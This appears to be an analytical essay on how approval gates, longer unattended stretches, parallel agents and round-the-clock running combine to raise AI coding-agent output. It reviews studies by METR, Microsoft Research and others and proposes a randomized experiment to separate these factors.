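Suppose for now that reviewers can keep up with the agents and that every hour an agent runs is equally useful. One week is then enough to show how longer tasks, more agents and more hours combine.

### One worked week

The developer works from nine to five on weekdays and takes 4 minutes to answer a request. The baseline is one agent that makes a blocking request after every 20 minutes of work on average. The next three rows each change one thing, and the last row has six agents with no gates.

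| Arrangement | Calculation | Agent-hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 × 20/24 | 33 |
| A request every 2 hours | 40 × 120/124 | 39 |
| Six agents | 40 × 4.04 | 162 |
| One agent left on all week | 33.3 + 5 × 1/3 | 35 |
| Six agents without gates, all week | 6 × 168 | 1,008 |

The 4.04 is the average number running when six agents share one person, from the machine-repair formula. The agent left on all week faces four nights and a weekend alone, and in each of these five gaps it runs for about 20 more minutes before it stops. (This assumes that the developer clears any open request before leaving.)

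Six unattended agents run for 30 times as many hours as the baseline agent. On their own, longer stretches of work add 16% to the baseline hours, leaving the agent on adds 5%, and using six agents multiplies the hours by 4.8. Multiplying these separate gains gives a factor of about 6, so most of the thirtyfold difference comes from the changes reinforcing one another.

### What longer stretches make possible

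| Running time between requests | One agent, working hours only | Most agents one person can keep running | Extra hours per agent on nights and weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 33 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 2 hours | 39 | 30 | 10 |
| 16 hours | 40 | 240 | 56 |
| No requests | 40 | No limit | 128 |

A single agent can gain at most 7 hours of running time during the working week from longer stretches, because it was already running most of the time. But lengthening the stretches from 20 minutes to 2 hours raises the number of agents one person can keep running from 5 to 30. It also lets each agent do about six times as much work on nights and weekends, although most of that time is still lost.

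A gated fleet can therefore match an unattended one if its agents rarely make requests. With a request every 2 hours, 30 open agents would run for a combined total of about 1,041 hours during the working week, slightly more than six unattended agents would run in all 168 hours of the week. The developer would be busy 87% of the time, which is probably too much for careful answers. The limit of 30 also falls back to 5 if the developer needs 24 minutes instead of 4 to catch up with two hours of work.

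Having people answer requests at night would also recover much of the gain. With someone always available, six agents that ask every 20 minutes would run for 679 hours a week, and six that ask every 2 hours would run for 970. Most of the hours lost in the gated week are therefore lost because nobody is there to answer. Having someone always available would take the working time of 4.2 people.

### Why the gain has no fixed shares

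The six unattended agents run for 975 more hours than the baseline agent. To divide that gain, one can remove the requests, add five agents and leave the agents on all week, one change after another, and credit each change with the hours it adds. The answer depends heavily on the order:

| Order of changes | Hours from removing requests | Hours from adding agents | Hours from leaving them on |
|---|---|---|---|
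| Requests, agents, all week | 7 | 200 | 768 |
| Agents, all week, requests | 836 | 128 | 10 |
| All week, requests, agents | 133 | 840 | 2 |

Whichever change comes last accounts for about 80% to 86% of the gain. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each change's contribution over all six possible orders. It attributes 32% of the gain to removing requests, 39% to adding agents and 29% to leaving them on. Averaging the percentage gains (on a logarithmic scale) instead of the added hours changes the shares to 29%, 49% and 22%.

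A developer who runs six gated agents would gain 78 hours a week by removing the approval requests during the day, 38 by opening six more agents, and 10 by leaving the six on overnight. Removing the requests and leaving the agents on would together add 846 hours.

### Task length is different from neglect time

In the example week, an agent's neglect time changes but the difficulty of its tasks doesn't. A fleet can have a long neglect time and a very short time horizon. Suppose six agents are converting files, and each file takes an agent one minute but would take a person five. The agents could work every night and all weekend without asking a question, but they would need about 46,000 files to stay busy.

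In the reverse case, a developer can run only a few agents at once. An agent that can complete a forty-hour job but asks about the design every 20 minutes still takes up a sixth of the developer's time, and it will stop soon after the developer leaves at five o'clock because nobody is there to answer its next question.

Longer tasks don't bring proportionally longer stretches in practice, either. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Johnston and colleagues report that the first message in a Codex thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to hand over a large task and then refine the result through smaller requests, so one long stretch may lead to several short ones.

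### What measurements of parallel running show

Measured gains in output are far smaller than thirtyfold. Adding autonomous agents to supervised ones was associated with about 14% more commits, and auto mode with 25% more pull requests. One reason is that most people don't have enough work for agents to do. The median OpenAI worker's agents run for about 12.5 hours in a five-day week, less than half the one-agent baseline. At the 99th percentile, the total is about 355 hours. That is well above the 200 hours possible in a 40-hour week if each agent needs a 4-minute answer every 20 minutes, so the heaviest users' agents probably need less attention than that.

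METR (2026) looked for a link between parallel running and time saved in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. For each day, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message, to get a time-savings factor. The table adds a column with this factor divided by the number of main agents running.

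| Staff member | Main agents running on average | Time-savings factor | Factor per agent | Hours of use per active day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

People who ran more agents tended to save more time. But A's time-savings factor was 5.5 times G's, while A ran only 2.2 times as many agents. Even if savings rose in proportion to the number of agents, that would leave a 2.5-fold difference unexplained.

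Longer stretches of unattended work could account for some of the gain. A wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more. If an agent works for three hours after a single message, METR's method counts only ten minutes of the person's time, so a long neglect time raises the factor even with one agent. A also used Claude Code for the most hours a day. Because A was ahead on all of these, records from seven people aren't enough to separate their effects.

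The factors probably overstate the value of the work too, and METR treats them as soft upper limits. In a check of eight pull requests from one person, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work that person would not otherwise have done. A's largest single saving, a factor of 196, came from two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The model estimated that this would take a human 13 hours, but it sounds more like 23 short tasks than one long one.

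An experiment at Microsoft Research gives better evidence about cause, though over a much shorter time. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers two small projects, each with six tasks and a 20-minute limit. For one of the projects, the developers had a tool that planned which tasks depended on others, kept a log for each agent and showed which agents needed attention. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute.

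The peak number of agents rose by only 41%, so better planning and fewer unnoticed requests may also have helped. But the developers didn't have to review or merge any code, and they felt no significant increase in control over the agents. In earlier interviews by Long and colleagues, 14 experienced users most often reported running three sessions at once. One described running five or six as "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", much as the queue model predicts.

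### Several agents on one task

The gain is much smaller when several agents share one task instead of working on unrelated ones.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, once with helper agents allowed and once without, keeping the model, prompt and time budget the same. Allowing helpers increased the average running time in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and token use rose to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the single-agent level. Of the 366 cases solved both ways, the run with helpers was at least 20% faster in only 46.

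The effect of adding helpers varied with the size of the task. Claude Code solved 59% of a set of short bug fixes with helpers, compared with 83% without them. On the benchmark with the longest tasks, it solved 21% with helpers, compared with 7% without them, although that is only four more tasks out of 28.

Poor coordination can waste the time that parallel work should save. In one failed run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent split parts of the job among 20 helpers and waited for all of them, assuming they had up to two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline, no agent tested the combined program, and it passed 92 of 440 tests. Across all the runs with helpers, about a quarter of the coordination failures that Li and colleagues identified involved agents writing to the same files or overwriting each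 other's results.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI models build whole programs from a description, with and without helpers using the same model. On randomly chosen tasks, helpers raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better.

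With GPT-5.6 Sol, helpers cut the average run from 27 to 19 minutes on one benchmark, but on the other, runs took about 40 minutes with or without helpers. The first benchmark tests each module separately. After five minutes, runs with helpers passed 47% of those tests, compared with 17% for a single agent. The second benchmark tests the whole program, so finished modules don't raise the score until an agent connects them.

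Lyu and colleagues also tested much longer runs, and the results suggest that some of the extra hours in the worked week are overvalued. One agent had already worked for many hours on a program that displays differences between files. It resumed its old session and spent another hour checking only syntax highlighting. Six hours later, the program still passed the same tests. Agents that started on the same code with an empty conversation got it to pass 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. An agent left on all night may therefore add little unless it starts a fresh session or moves to another task.

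### The case for task length

Adding agents can't make up for a short time horizon when a job can't be divided among them, as with the Minecraft tasks that Kim and colleagues tested.

Even when a job can be split, someone often has to split it. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed spent considerable effort deciding how to divide work and keeping agents from interfering with one another. Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to specify each one-hour piece of a 40-hour job and fit it to the others. The 40 pieces then take nearly seven hours of the developer's time. If an agent can do the whole job from a single 40-minute brief, the developer can hand over ten times as much work in a week. If the agent succeeds only half the time, the developer still gets five times as much done, as long as failures are quick to spot.

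A better model can also reduce the need for parallel agents. On 16 hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that helpers added 8.8 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 2.8 with the later GPT-6.1 Sol. A single agent using the newer model worked for an average of 67 minutes before it stopped on its own, compared with 32 for the older one. It also checked its own work more, and extra checking had been one of the main benefits of helpers.

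Kwa (2026) describes a game at METR that explored much longer horizons. Three researchers spent two hours acting out two working days, pretending to have agents with a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times the best at the time. Most people guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the real agents. If a 17-fold increase in horizon triples output, then

speed-up = 17^0.39 = 3

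and each doubling of the horizon raises output by about 31%. A fivefold gain would make that 48%. These are guesses from a game, and Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated them.

The players expected nights to become much more useful once agents could handle long tasks. Agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score, so researchers would have to arrange their projects to have a suitable task ready each evening. Kwa also sketched a future research project that takes 42 days but includes only about 8 hours of agent work, apart from running the evaluations. The rest of the time goes to experiments, outside data and people's feedback, so even infinitely fast agents would shorten the project by less than 1%.

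### An experiment to separate the factors

METR's attempt to repeat its 2025 trial shows how hard it is to measure these gains. METR (2026) let 57 developers choose their own tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. Some couldn't say how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while the agent ran. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more.

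A better test for this question would give every developer agents with the same model and change only how they run. Researchers could randomly assign each developer-week to one of eight combinations:

- human approval during the work, or review only at the end
- one agent or six
- agents running only in working hours, or all week

METR suggests getting around its own problems with fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments, and both would suit this design. Fixed task lists would stop developers from holding back the work that agents do best. Half the lists could contain many short, independent tasks, and the other half could contain a few long jobs with dependent steps, with every list adding up to the same amount of human work. That would separate task length from neglect time. Another group could keep the gates and have staff answer requests at night, and one more could use ordinary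 scripts for the short tasks.

The researchers should measure how much work is accepted each week by reviewers who don't know how the agents ran. The researchers should also record everyone's time, including the reviewers', and count faults found later.

The experiment need not be huge. If a developer's weekly output typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, about 48 developer-weeks would give an 80% chance of detecting a change that raises output by half. Detecting that one change makes another 50% more effective would take about 190 developer-weeks. The interactions in the worked week are much larger: leaving one agent on all week adds 5% if it asks every 20 minutes and 320% if it never asks. About 16 developer-weeks could reveal a difference of that size. The reviewers would need enough time to examine everything, or their own limit could make all eight arrangements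 look equally productive.
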